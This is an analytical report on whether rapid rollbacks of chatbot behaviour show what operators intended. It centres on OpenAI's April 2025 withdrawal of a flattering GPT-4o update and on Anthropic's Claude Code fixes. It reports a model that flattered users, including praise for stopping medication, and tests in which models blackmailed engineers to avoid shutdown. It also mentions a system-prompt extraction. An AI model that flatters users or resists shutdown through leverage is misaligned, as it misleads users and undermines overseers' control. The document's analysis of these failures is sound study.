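# Rapid rollbacks of chatbot behaviour as evidence of what operators intended

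## How chatbot behaviour is set, changed and withdrawn

A rollback returns a working computer system to an earlier version. Companies that run chatbots use rollbacks, along with several quicker and slower remedies, when people object to a chatbot's new behaviour, and they often say they never intended that behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began to withdraw an update three days after finishing its release, because the new version flattered users. OpenAI described these effects as unintended in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The reversal alone is weak evidence of what the company wanted or knew at release, because it would look much the same from outside whether the company was correcting an accident, abandoning a risk it had knowingly taken, or dropping a design it had liked until complaints came in.

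In this report, an operator is the company that trains or runs a deployed chatbot and can change its behaviour. (Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses the word for its business customers instead.) Operators shape behaviour in several ways, some with far less predictable results than others.

### Where the behaviour comes from

Every chatbot of this kind is built on a language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. This training gives the model its knowledge and a huge range of possible ways of responding, since the text includes kind, rude, careful and reckless writers, and nobody picks among them one by one. The next stage, post-training, narrows that range.

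OpenAI describes its post-training as having two steps. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then gives the model prompts, rates the answers, and adjusts the model to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely and poorly rated kinds less likely. The ratings come from reward signals, which are scores for such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's final behaviour.

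Changing those weights can change a model's manner without anyone asking for it. In an invented example, a frank answer to somebody's business plan scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80 per cent of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.82 to 0.74, and training makes frankness more common. If the two scores count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.70. Whoever raised the weight on approval did so deliberately, but perhaps only hoping to make the chatbot listen better to its users.

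Operators sometimes cannot tell what produced a behaviour. In 2025 tests, models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes took drastic actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic did not at first know what caused these failures.

The system prompt gives the operator more direct control. It is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the operator places before the user's first message in every conversation. Users seldom see it. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), even outside developers who build products on its models may not know that such messages exist. A prompt can change a chatbot's overall manner. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a system prompt change in January 2026 that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Because someone has to write the instructions, a prompt is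 better evidence of what its author wanted than a reward signal is, though a line in it can still have unexpected effects.

Ordinary software around the model supplies whatever else it receives along with the user's words, such as search results, notes from earlier conversations (the product's memory) and, on some services, recent public posts. This software also controls settings such as how long the model works on a problem before replying. A fault in it can make a chatbot's answers worse without any change to the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a period of worse answers from Claude, between August and early September 2025, to three bugs in the company's infrastructure.

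### The remedies and how long they take

Editing the system prompt is usually the quickest remedy, taking hours, because the operator only has to send new text to its servers. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its prompt late on the same Sunday it concluded that the update was misbehaving. However, an edit doesn't change the model itself, so it may weaken a trained habit without removing it.

Restoring an earlier model takes about a day if the operator has one ready. OpenAI's full rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. A rollback also removes every other change in the update. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release. The company had intended that version to improve the length of answers, but rolled it back after automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content.

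An operator can switch off a feature or limit who may use it about as fast as it can edit a prompt, since the software already has controls for both. OpenAI launched its o3-pro model in June 2025 with temporary chats disabled while it resolved a technical issue, and it often restricts a new model to paying subscribers. Such measures reduce the number of people who encounter a behaviour but do not change the model, so anyone who keeps access may still see it.

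Retraining is much slower. The operator has to work out what produced the behaviour, gather new examples or reweight the reward signals, train the model, and run its checks again. As a rough guide to the pace, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in about a year. Retiring a model removes its behaviour from the product, but people come to rely on particular models, so operators tend to give notice. OpenAI's notice periods for ChatGPT models in 2026 ran from 15 to 90 days.

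An operator that takes three months to fix a chatbot's behaviour may be as determined as one that does it overnight, if the first had to retrain a model and the second only had to edit a prompt.

### What an operator can know before release

Operators test their models before release, and these tests affect what they can plausibly claim not to have known. OpenAI describes four kinds. Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of questions about anything from mathematics to personality and score the answers. Experienced staff spend time talking to the model and judge how it feels to use. Safety evaluations mostly test for direct harm by malicious users. Finally, in an A/B test, the company gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the two versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

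Interconnects, an AI newsletter, put the number of signals to check before a release in the hundreds. With that many, some are likely to look bad before any launch, and it is still quite possible that nobody has measured the thing that later goes wrong. An A/B test records that people liked an answer, but not whether they liked it because it helped them or because it flattered them.

Operators also write behaviour specifications, documents that state how their models should behave. Examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026). These documents are the closest thing to a written record of what operators intend. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a public target that helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". Critics have used it that way. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune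 (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a flattering model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

A breach of the specification is only weak evidence of an accident, because breaches are common. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts that together touch every policy section of the company's Model Spec. An automated grader scored each response from 1 to 7, with 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute figures too seriously, since they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how people use the models, and they graded older models against a newer version of the Spec. Even so, an operator that releases a model knowing that a fair number of its answers will depart from the specification has accepted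 departures in general, though it may not have foreseen any particular one. In its constitution, Anthropic likewise calls its training methods "imperfect and imprecise".

The documents also change. OpenAI says it treats a mismatch between what a model learns in training and the Spec as a serious bug, which it may fix by changing either the behaviour or the Spec. The company revised the Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026. The October 2026 revision, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces, reorganised the guidance around five values and dropped most of the detailed advice on style. Anyone using a specification as evidence needs the version in force on the day of the release in question.

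### What "unintended" can cover

Suppose a restaurant owner turns up the music. If the owner does this to make diners finish and leave, their leaving is the aim. If the owner only wants a livelier room but knows the noise will keep the family upstairs awake, the owner foresees the lost sleep and accepts it. A more considerate owner might foresee the lost sleep but wrongly expect the thick ceiling to prevent it. The owner might also fail to foresee an effect at all, such as the bass shaking a vase off a shelf upstairs.

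The owner could naturally say "I never intended that" about the vase and about the sleepless family, whether the owner accepted their lost sleep or trusted the ceiling. Philosophers disagree about when this excuse holds. Jeremy Bentham counted foreseen consequences as intended in an indirect sense, while his opponents sharply distinguish what people intend from what they merely foresee. German criminal law draws an important distinction between people who foresee a possible harm: someone who accepts it can act with a form of intent, while someone who trusts that it will not occur is only negligent. The owner's state of mind hardly matters to someone who follows the management theorist Stafford Beer's maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does".

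Under the German boundary, a behaviour is unintended if the operator neither aimed at it nor knowingly accepted it when deploying the system. A behaviour is tolerated if the operator did not aim at it but knew about it and left it in place. The same behaviour can therefore go from unintended to tolerated once the operator learns of it and does nothing.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from the spring of 2026, addresses users' complaints that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had been getting worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes.

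- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning, to end long delays. Its tests had shown slightly less intelligent results and much faster ones, so it foresaw the loss and accepted it. It reversed the change after 34 days, having first tried to make the setting easier for users to find and change.
- On 26 March it released code to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. Nobody had foreseen this, and the code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. The company needed over a week to find the cause and fixed it after 15 days.
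- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. It had looked for a loss of quality in several weeks of testing and found none. A broader set of tests then showed a drop of 3 per cent, and the company removed the line, four days after adding it.

In the same post, Anthropic writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true of all three changes if "intentionally" means "as the goal". The lower reasoning default is a harder case if the word also covers a loss that the company knew about and judged worth the gain. Anthropic itself calls that change the wrong trade-off. The bug, though unintended, lasted longer than the deliberate but misjudged prompt, because engineers had to find it first.

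OpenAI's wording varies in a similar way. When it shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026, it lowered the Standard and Light settings on purpose and, by its account, the Extended setting "unintentionally", meaning by mistake. It restored Extended 25 days later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation of the April 2025 withdrawal, says more loosely that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have "unintended side effects", which could equally describe a side effect nobody had thought of or a known risk.

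It is also unclear whose intention counts as the operator's. OpenAI says dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec. Other people may choose reward signals, run tests or approve a launch, and they may disagree. Before the April 2025 release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. Anthropic offers one answer in its constitution, though for a different purpose. It tells Claude to defer to the company's official decision-making processes, and to treat any individual or group at the company that bypasses them as having no legitimate authority. On that view, the operator intends what its authorised decision-makers intend. But a company could then avoid blame by keeping bad news from those decision-makers. It seems better to start with the people who had the power to release or withdraw the behaviour, and to record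 separately what others in the company knew and whether they passed it on.

### Reading a response

The first question in each case is when the operator knew about the behaviour. A warning before release shows that someone foresaw it, but not whether the operator accepted the risk or wrongly dismissed it. The evidence usually comes from a post-mortem, the operator's published account of what went wrong. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's post-mortem to a good report on a service outage. Post-mortems can be frank and detailed, but the operator chooses what to include.

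The speed of an operator's response is meaningful only when measured from when it learned of the behaviour and compared with how long its chosen remedy usually takes. For example, a week is slow for editing a prompt but very fast for retraining a model.

What the operator changed also matters. An operator that removes the reward signal behind a behaviour gives up something it had built into training. Adding a sentence to the prompt, or moving the feature behind a subscription, may address the complaints without removing their cause.

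Behaviour that an operator leaves alone or later brings back can also be evidence of what the operator intended. This evidence can take months to appear, long after the news coverage has stopped, and is harder to attribute to haste. Anthropic says of its own role in shaping Claude's personality that "even inaction is a kind of action", and the same is true when an operator knows about a behaviour, could remove it, and keeps it.

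## Can a later response show what was intended?

When an operator withdraws a behaviour at once, people tend to conclude that it never wanted it. When an operator leaves a behaviour alone, they tend to conclude that it did. Both conclusions rest on the same assumption about how companies act, and the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. An operator that can remove a behaviour cheaply will remove it if it does not want it.
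2. The operator removed this behaviour (or did not remove it).
3. So the operator did not want it (or did want it).

### Testing the argument

Only the version about inaction is valid. If a café's lights are always off when it is shut, then lights that are on show that it is open, but lights that are off don't show that it is shut, because a fuse may have blown. Similarly, if operators always remove behaviours they do not want, an operator that leaves a behaviour in place must want it. A removal doesn't prove that the behaviour was unwanted, since an operator may also drop a behaviour it likes when keeping it would do the company too much harm. The argument from removal would also need the premise that operators always keep the behaviours they want, which few people would believe of a company in the middle of a scandal.

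The version about inaction assumes that operators remove unwanted behaviour whenever they can do so easily. This is often false. An operator first has to know about the behaviour and find its cause, which took Anthropic over a week for the Claude Code bug. Removing the behaviour can also mean losing things the operator wants to keep, such as the other improvements in an update or some of a chatbot's friendliness. Companies also have other faults to fix, so a silly verbal habit can wait for months even if nobody there likes it.

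It is more plausible that an operator removes a behaviour when it minds the behaviour more than the trouble of removing it. If so, an operator that does nothing minded the behaviour less than that trouble. Inaction is fairly damning if a prompt edit would have solved the problem, but an operator that would have had to retrain the model could have minded much more and still not acted.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether an operator "removed the behaviour", because they have only its announcement and whatever answers they happen to see afterwards. If the restored version still flatters users, but less, the operator has removed only the extreme flattery, and it usually gets to choose whether people discuss that or the flattery that remains.

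Even a sound version of the argument would show only what the operator wanted when it responded, and by then it had probably learned things it did not know at release. Wanting also differs from intending, since an operator that knowingly tolerated a behaviour can truthfully say it never wanted it.

### The purpose of a system is what it does

Stafford Beer's maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID) is the best-known case for judging an organisation by what it keeps doing. Beer was a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He used the phrase in his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise* and in many later talks. In *What is cybernetics?* (2002), a lecture he gave in Valladolid, he recommended it as "bald fact" and as a better starting point than the usual assumptions about good intentions. He also said there is no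 sense in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do.

Beer's own examples were half joking. In one, his local garage waited so long for spare parts that his car broke down in other ways before they came. He guessed that the manufacturer wanted to keep as little money as possible tied up in stock, but to him it was running a system for not supplying spare parts. Beer accepted that the observer imputes a purpose to a system. The trade magazine Quality Digest quotes him as writing that a good observer will do this "from its actions and thus from the resultant state". Two observers can therefore impute different purposes to the same system without claiming to know what people inside it were thinking. On this reading, the maxim is not about intention and cannot help establish it.

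Popular uses of the maxim often claim more. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, advises readers to start by assuming that a system's results are "precisely what it was designed to do". Dash argues that a prison system is working correctly when it holds innocent people in deadly conditions because they cannot afford bail. Dash adds that intent matters much less than impact, but by using the word "designed" reintroduces the intention that Beer had left out. Anyone who applies this assumption to chatbots will have to treat every failure as intended.

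In April 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID) by taking it literally. Read that way, the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of the New York bus system is to emit carbon dioxide. Alexander objected that organisations fail at hard tasks and have side effects, and that we need the word "purpose" to say so. A follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025), imagines a government department that exists to emit carbon dioxide and has pipes along which people sometimes ride motorcycles. The department and the bus system both move people and both pollute, and it is hard to explain how they differ without distinguishing aims from side effects.

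Alexander also argued that knowing an organisation's aim helps people predict what it will do next, even when it keeps failing. Iran's intelligence service has repeatedly failed to stop Israeli infiltration, but an observer who thinks it is trying to will be better at predicting that it will question security staff and intercept messages than one who has ruled that aim out. This gives a test of what operators intended. A company that did not want its chatbot to flatter people should go on to do things that make little sense otherwise, such as building a test for flattery and holding back models that fail it.

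Alexander's critics mostly defended a narrower claim than the original slogan. The most common version was that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, one should consider whether it is succeeding at another purpose. Alexander agreed, but thought that people mostly used the slogan to avoid considering the question. Reddy (2025), in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, proposed two conditions for applying the slogan. The behaviour has to be a stable pattern, and the system has to be capable of producing something else if people changed its structure. A hospital that cannot cure every cancer fails the second condition. A civil service that rewards caution and punishes haste meets both, even if its leaders say they want rapid innovation.

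Reddy also distinguishes the goals of individuals from the purposes of systems. An institution's founders may have had one goal while its present leaders have another and its staff mostly want promotion, and averaging these would give a goal that nobody holds. This is a fair point about institutions, but it makes the maxim less useful for judging an operator's denial. When a company calls a behaviour unintended, it makes a claim about what its decision-makers aimed at or accepted, and so about goals in Reddy's sense.

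A commenter called Rob, whom Alexander quotes, gave the version closest to the question about operators. Rob pointed out that Beer spent a career listening to clients defend failing systems by restating what the systems were for. Rob argued that once people know the outcomes, carrying on with the system amounts to tacitly accepting them. This argument loses nothing without the word "purpose", and is then very close to the definition of tolerated behaviour.

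The narrower versions of the maxim barely apply to a behaviour that lasted three days, because that is too short for a stable pattern. Donella Meadows, a systems theorist on whom one of Alexander's commenters relied, advised people to watch a system for a while before deducing its purpose. Dash's version does apply, but it implies too much. If everything a system does is by design, then the company's withdrawal of the behaviour was by design as well as its release.

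The answer depends largely on whether one watches the model over those three days, when it flatters people, or the company over a year, when it releases new behaviours and takes some of them back after complaints. Another of Alexander's examples is similar. Taken literally, the maxim makes it the British government's purpose to propose a controversial sentencing policy, stand firm for a while and then give in, which is absurd as an account of what any government is for. But if a company went through the same cycle five times in a year, one could reasonably infer that it had come to rely on the public to find its mistakes.

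A behaviour that returns after each repair is much better evidence. Reddy points out that we can tell what a thermostat is for because it counteracts every departure from the set temperature. If flattery keeps coming back, something is probably restoring it, perhaps a reward signal for user approval that has the same effect in each new round of training. By the second return, the operator knows that its repairs are not working. If it repairs the symptoms again and leaves the reward signal alone, it starts to look as if it accepts the behaviour. But it may only have failed to find the cause, and outsiders may be unable to tell the difference for a long time.

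One way to tell a mistake from toleration is to look at incentives. *The Purpose of a System is what it Rewards* (robotelvis, 2025) amends Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. The amendment suits chatbots unusually well, since operators literally reward their models with scores. A commenter, Daniel V, thought it an improvement that still generalised too far, because a system can fall short of its purpose. If an operator rewards user approval in the hope that the model will listen better, and it flatters users instead, the reward is at first evidence only of a mistake. It becomes evidence of toleration if the operator keeps it after finding out its effect.

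In *'Systems Intentionality'* (2024), the legal scholar Elise Bant proposes an approach that would let courts reason similarly about companies in general. Bant argues that corporations show their states of mind through the systems of conduct, policies and practices they actually follow. On that view, an operator's ordinary routine for approving releases would be better evidence of its state of mind than anything it did in the week of a scandal.

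### Answering for what one fails to change

The American philosopher Peter French considered organisations that do harm by accident. His example was an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight to Antarctica that crashed into Mount Erebus on 28 November 1979, killing all 257 people aboard. A Royal Commission put most of the blame on airline staff, who had changed the route in the aircraft's computer without telling the crew. Nobody had intended a crash, so the airline would not be responsible if responsibility required an intention to do the harm.

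French (1984), in *The principle of responsive adjustment in corporate moral responsibility*, uses the crash to test another account. Under his principle, people and corporations can be morally accountable for harm they did not intend if they fail to change their ways to prevent a repetition. The airline's responsibility for the crash then depends partly on what it did about its procedures afterwards.

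Quaid (1998), in *The Assessment of Corporate Criminal Liability on the Basis of Corporate Identity*, sets out French's argument that later conduct can change someone's responsibility for an event that is already over. Refusing to change is itself an intentional act, even if it takes the form of studied indifference. People usually take their past actions into account when they form new intentions, so somebody who knows what their conduct caused and carries on with it takes the earlier harm into their present intention, which in French's words "loops back to retrieve the actions that caused the evil". The agent becomes answerable for the harm much as if they had intended it, but Quaid stresses that French's principle does not attribute any intention to the original act.

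Not everyone will accept that a later response can make someone to blame for an earlier accident. Frankfurt (2008), in *Inadvertence and Moral Responsibility*, denies that people are morally responsible for what they bring about inadvertently, and considers instead what response we might reasonably expect from them. One could agree with Frankfurt about the accident and still blame the person for refusing to change. The airline would then be at fault for keeping dangerous procedures, but keeping them would not make it responsible for the deaths on Mount Erebus.

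This dispute matters less for chatbots, because a deployed behaviour is ongoing. The 1968 English case *Fagan*, which Quaid describes, is a closer parallel than the air crash. A driver accidentally ran his car onto a police officer's foot, then refused to move it when the officer asked. The court held that the driver's later intent could attach to an act that was still going on, so it didn't have to suppose that he had aimed for the foot. An operator that learns its chatbot is harming users and leaves it running is in the driver's position, even if the release was an accident.

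The Australian legal scholar Brent Fisse reached a similar position from a practical problem in criminal law. Companies almost never adopt a criminal policy in writing, and most have standard documents that forbid crime, so prosecutors can rarely prove that a company had a guilty policy at the time of the offence. Under Fisse's solution, as Quaid reports it, policy-makers who learn of the offence get a reasonable opportunity to work out how to prevent another, and the court assesses the company's fault by how they react. Fisse called this reactive fault. John Braithwaite, a criminologist who developed a wider model of corporate accountability with Fisse, describes it in *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment* (2022) as fault for failing to respond responsibly to crime that an organisation has detected. The test is the organisation's good faith and what it does to put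 things right.

The problem that Fisse describes also applies to behaviour specifications used as evidence. A company can point to a document that forbids flattery just as it can point to a policy that forbids bribery, but neither proves much about what its managers were willing to accept. The response has the further advantage that it is easier to treat as the company's own, because a formal response normally comes from people with authority to act for the company. The original mistake may be the work of a few engineers, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* explains that philosophers disagree about whether groups can be responsible as groups or only through their members.

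Neither French's principle nor reactive fault reveals an earlier intention. French adds a ground for blame that does not need one, and Fisse changes what the prosecutor has to prove. A company whose chatbot did harm by pure accident would be at fault under both if it then did nothing. A company that had wanted the harmful behaviour, but cleaned up promptly and in good faith, would avoid this particular kind of fault, though it could still be guilty in the ordinary way. (Courts have rules of their own about using repairs as evidence, which also treat fixing a problem and admitting fault as separate things.)

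A company's failure to react can still be evidence of what it intended. Quaid thinks the most promising way to prove a company's intention or knowledge is to show that it ratified an employee's illegal act, for example by not disciplining the employee. Ratification requires knowledge of the act, and so suggests tacit approval, but it doesn't show when that approval began. A company that accepts a practice today quite possibly accepted it last month, since attitudes inside organisations tend to change slowly. But it may also have strongly objected last month and changed its mind after seeing the sales figures.

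Quaid would also count a policy of keeping senior officials ignorant of illegal acts as evidence of intention, if the company adopted the policy to shield them. If nobody had merely thought to tell them, that would at most suggest negligence. Either could be true of an operator whose executives never hear about its testers' doubts.

### What a choice reveals

Economists have long argued about whether people's actions show what they want. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behaviour that relied only on choices, not on speculation about what consumers were thinking. A shopper who buys apples when pears are available at the same price has revealed a preference for apples.

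The standard objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman illustrates this with Romeo, who kills himself because he wrongly believes Juliet is dead, although he would much rather live with her. Anyone who inferred his preferences from his choice alone would get them badly wrong. Similarly, an operator that leaves a flattering model in place might like the flattery because it keeps users coming back, or might believe the complaints come from a handful of people and most answers are fine. Distinguishing these explanations requires separate evidence of what the operator believed, such as test results or internal messages.

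The operator's options also change between release and withdrawal. At release, it chooses between a new model and the old one. A week later, it may be choosing between a new model that has caused a scandal and an old one that has not. It could prefer the new behaviour both times and still withdraw it because of the scandal, without being inconsistent.

Repetition makes the inference safer, but it can still be wrong. Alexander discusses students who write every essay the night before and get terrible grades. In Alexander's view, the cause is more often hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give far too much weight to what is immediate, than the secret wish to fail that some self-help writers would suggest. Companies can put things off in a similar way. If the next launch seems more urgent than an old fault every week, the fault may survive for a year without anyone having decided to keep it,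 so its survival doesn't show that the operator wanted it from the start.

### Putting numbers on a response

A response can be evidence of an earlier intention without proving it, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives a way to express how strong the evidence is. In its odds form, for a behaviour that was either unintended or tolerated, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence if unintended ÷ probability of the evidence if tolerated)

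The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If both kinds of operator would probably respond in the same way, the ratio is close to 1 and the evidence hardly changes the odds, however dramatic the response looked.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often operators of either kind respond quickly. Suppose an observer starts at even odds that a behaviour was unintended, and the operator then withdraws it within days. Suppose also that the probability of such a quick withdrawal is 0.8 if the behaviour was unintended, since some operators would struggle to find the fault, and 0.5 if the operator had tolerated the behaviour until the public found out, since publicity gives that operator a reason to act too. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6, so the odds are now 1.6 to 1. The probability that the behaviour was unintended is therefore 1.6 ÷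 2.6, or about 62 per cent.

So the quick withdrawal has raised the observer's estimate that the behaviour was unintended from 50 per cent to 62. Without a quick withdrawal, the estimate would have fallen to about 29 per cent, because on the same assumptions that outcome has a probability of 0.2 if the behaviour was unintended and 0.5 if the operator tolerated it. Inaction is therefore the stronger evidence here, as it was in the argument at the start.

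Now suppose the observer finds that the restored version keeps a milder form of the behaviour, and that the probability of this is 0.3 if the behaviour was unintended and 0.7 if the operator had tolerated it. The new likelihood ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying 1.6 by 0.43 gives odds of about 0.69 to 1, or a probability of about 41 per cent, that the behaviour was unintended, so the remaining behaviour outweighs the rapid rollback as evidence.

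This multiplication assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis. Once the observer knows whether the behaviour was unintended or tolerated, the speed of the withdrawal should not help them predict whether a milder form remains. That is doubtful, because the fastest way to withdraw a model is often to restore the previous one, which may already have had a milder form of the same behaviour. Finding a milder form would then be unsurprising even if the behaviour was unintended. If its probability in that case is 0.5 and not 0.3, the final figure rises from 41 per cent to 53, and the other hypothesis becomes the more likely one.

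The observer's initial belief makes an even larger difference. With the original numbers, an observer who began 80 per cent confident that the behaviour was unintended would end at about 73 per cent, and one who began at 20 per cent would end at about 15. They could agree on what the operator did and still disagree about what it intended. Both would also have ignored the possibility that the operator intended the behaviour and dropped it only under pressure. To include it, they would need to estimate how likely such an operator was to respond in the same way.

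The rule also shows when a repeated pattern deserves the weight that defenders of Beer's maxim give it. Suppose that after each repair, a behaviour is twice as likely to return if the operator tolerates it as if the operator does not. Three independent returns would change the odds from even to 8 to 1 in favour of toleration, a probability of about 89 per cent. But if a single undiscovered fault caused all three, the second and third returns would add very little evidence.

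## OpenAI withdraws a flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The withdrawal is unusually well documented. OpenAI published two accounts of it within a week of the update's release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later reconstructed the decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

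### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. In its release notes, OpenAI announced better problem-solving in science and mathematics, changes to how the model saved memories, and "subtle changes" that would make it more proactive in conversation. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI also claimed better "vibes", according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). So the company meant to change the model's personality, though it expected the change to be small.

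Users complained the same day. When one wrote on the Friday that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", Altman quickly agreed and said he would fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). By Saturday he had conceded that the new version "glazes too much", slang for praising excessively, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

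Over the weekend, users posted many examples on social media. One asked ChatGPT, in deliberately misspelt English, to guess the user's IQ, and it guessed 130 to 145. Another proposed a business selling literal "shit on a stick", and ChatGPT replied, "It's not just smart — it's genius" (Willison, 2025). Other answers were dangerous. When a user announced a plan to stop taking medication, ChatGPT's reply began "I am so proud of you", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025).

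People share the most outrageous answers they get, so the screenshots show how extreme the flattery could be but not how often it was that extreme. When a reporter from The Star asked ChatGPT if they were one of the smartest and most interesting people alive, it replied only "one of the most interesting people I know". But OpenAI may have changed the model's instructions by then.

On Sunday the 27th, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", although he thought parts of it were very good. In the same post, quoted in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025), he promised some fixes that day and others during the week. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt. On Monday the 28th it began the full rollback to an earlier version, which took around 24 hours. Free users had the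 earlier version by Tuesday, and paying users were due to get it later that day. OpenAI published a short explanation on Tuesday the 29th and a much longer post-mortem on Friday 2 May.

The fault was in the model's training, but the prompt change led some people to blame the prompt. OpenAI did not publish its prompts, but a well-known hacker had tricked ChatGPT into revealing both versions. The old one told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, said the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now found an antidote. Willison (2025) first blamed the "vibe" line, then added a correction saying OpenAI had confirmed that the line was not the cause and that the new prompt was a stopgap until the rollback. Other observers reported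 that the line had been in the prompt for much longer.

OpenAI made its first fix about two days after Altman's reply on the Friday and restored the earlier version after about four. It could have edited the prompt sooner, since that takes only hours, but this was still a fast response for a large service. The company says it spent the weekend watching early usage and feedback, and that by Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as expected.

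### How the model came to flatter

For an update of this kind, OpenAI's engineers make many small adjustments to the training process, test many of them separately, combine them in one model and then evaluate that model for launch. In this case the adjustments included better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone.

One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to favour answers that agree with them. In its post-mortem, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company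 had no evidence of a general effect.

The invented business plan from earlier shows how adjustments that seem harmless can add up. The frank answer scored 0.82 and the flattering one 0.74, a lead of 0.08. Suppose three adjustments each cut this lead by 0.03. The frank answer is still ahead by 0.05 after any one of them and by 0.02 after any two. With all three, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.01, and training begins to make flattery more common. Engineers who tested the adjustments one at a time would have seen the frank answer score higher every time.

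This explains why the parts passed their tests, but not why the whole model did. A likely reason is that OpenAI's user trial counted some of the same things as the new reward signal, such as thumbs-up ratings. A model trained to earn those ratings will tend to do well in such a trial, so the trial was a poor check on that part of the training.

The trial also asked people to compare answers side by side, which has its own weakness. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, guessed that people prefer the more flattering of two answers but hate flattery when it is constant. Piper compared the update to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that did well in taste tests and then enraged Coca-Cola's customers.

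OpenAI's public explanation changed during that week. McLaughlin first pointed to the prompt. In its statement of 29 April, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company did not describe the combination of changes and the weakened primary signal until 2 May, and it still called this an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which the teams that work on ChatGPT gathered in an impromptu war room on the Monday, reviewed what had gone into the update, and found that they had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked.

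It is also unclear whether OpenAI's use of thumbs-up data was new. The first statement says OpenAI already used it to shape its models, while the post-mortem says the update "introduced an additional reward signal" based on it. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reports that Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, took this to be the first time the company had used the data in that way. Both descriptions could be true if OpenAI had previously used the data for something other than a direct reward.

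The changing explanations suggest that OpenAI was looking for a cause it did not know. This is evidence against it having trained the model to flatter people on purpose, since it would then have known the cause. It is not evidence that OpenAI missed the flattery before launch, because the company could have noticed it without knowing what produced it.

### What OpenAI knew before the launch

OpenAI already knew that its models could be sycophantic. In October 2024 Joanne Jang, its head of model behaviour, told the Financial Times that after an attempt to make ChatGPT less preachy and more cheerful, the model was "maybe overly friendly". In February 2025 the company addressed the problem in its behaviour specification, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode* reported at the time.

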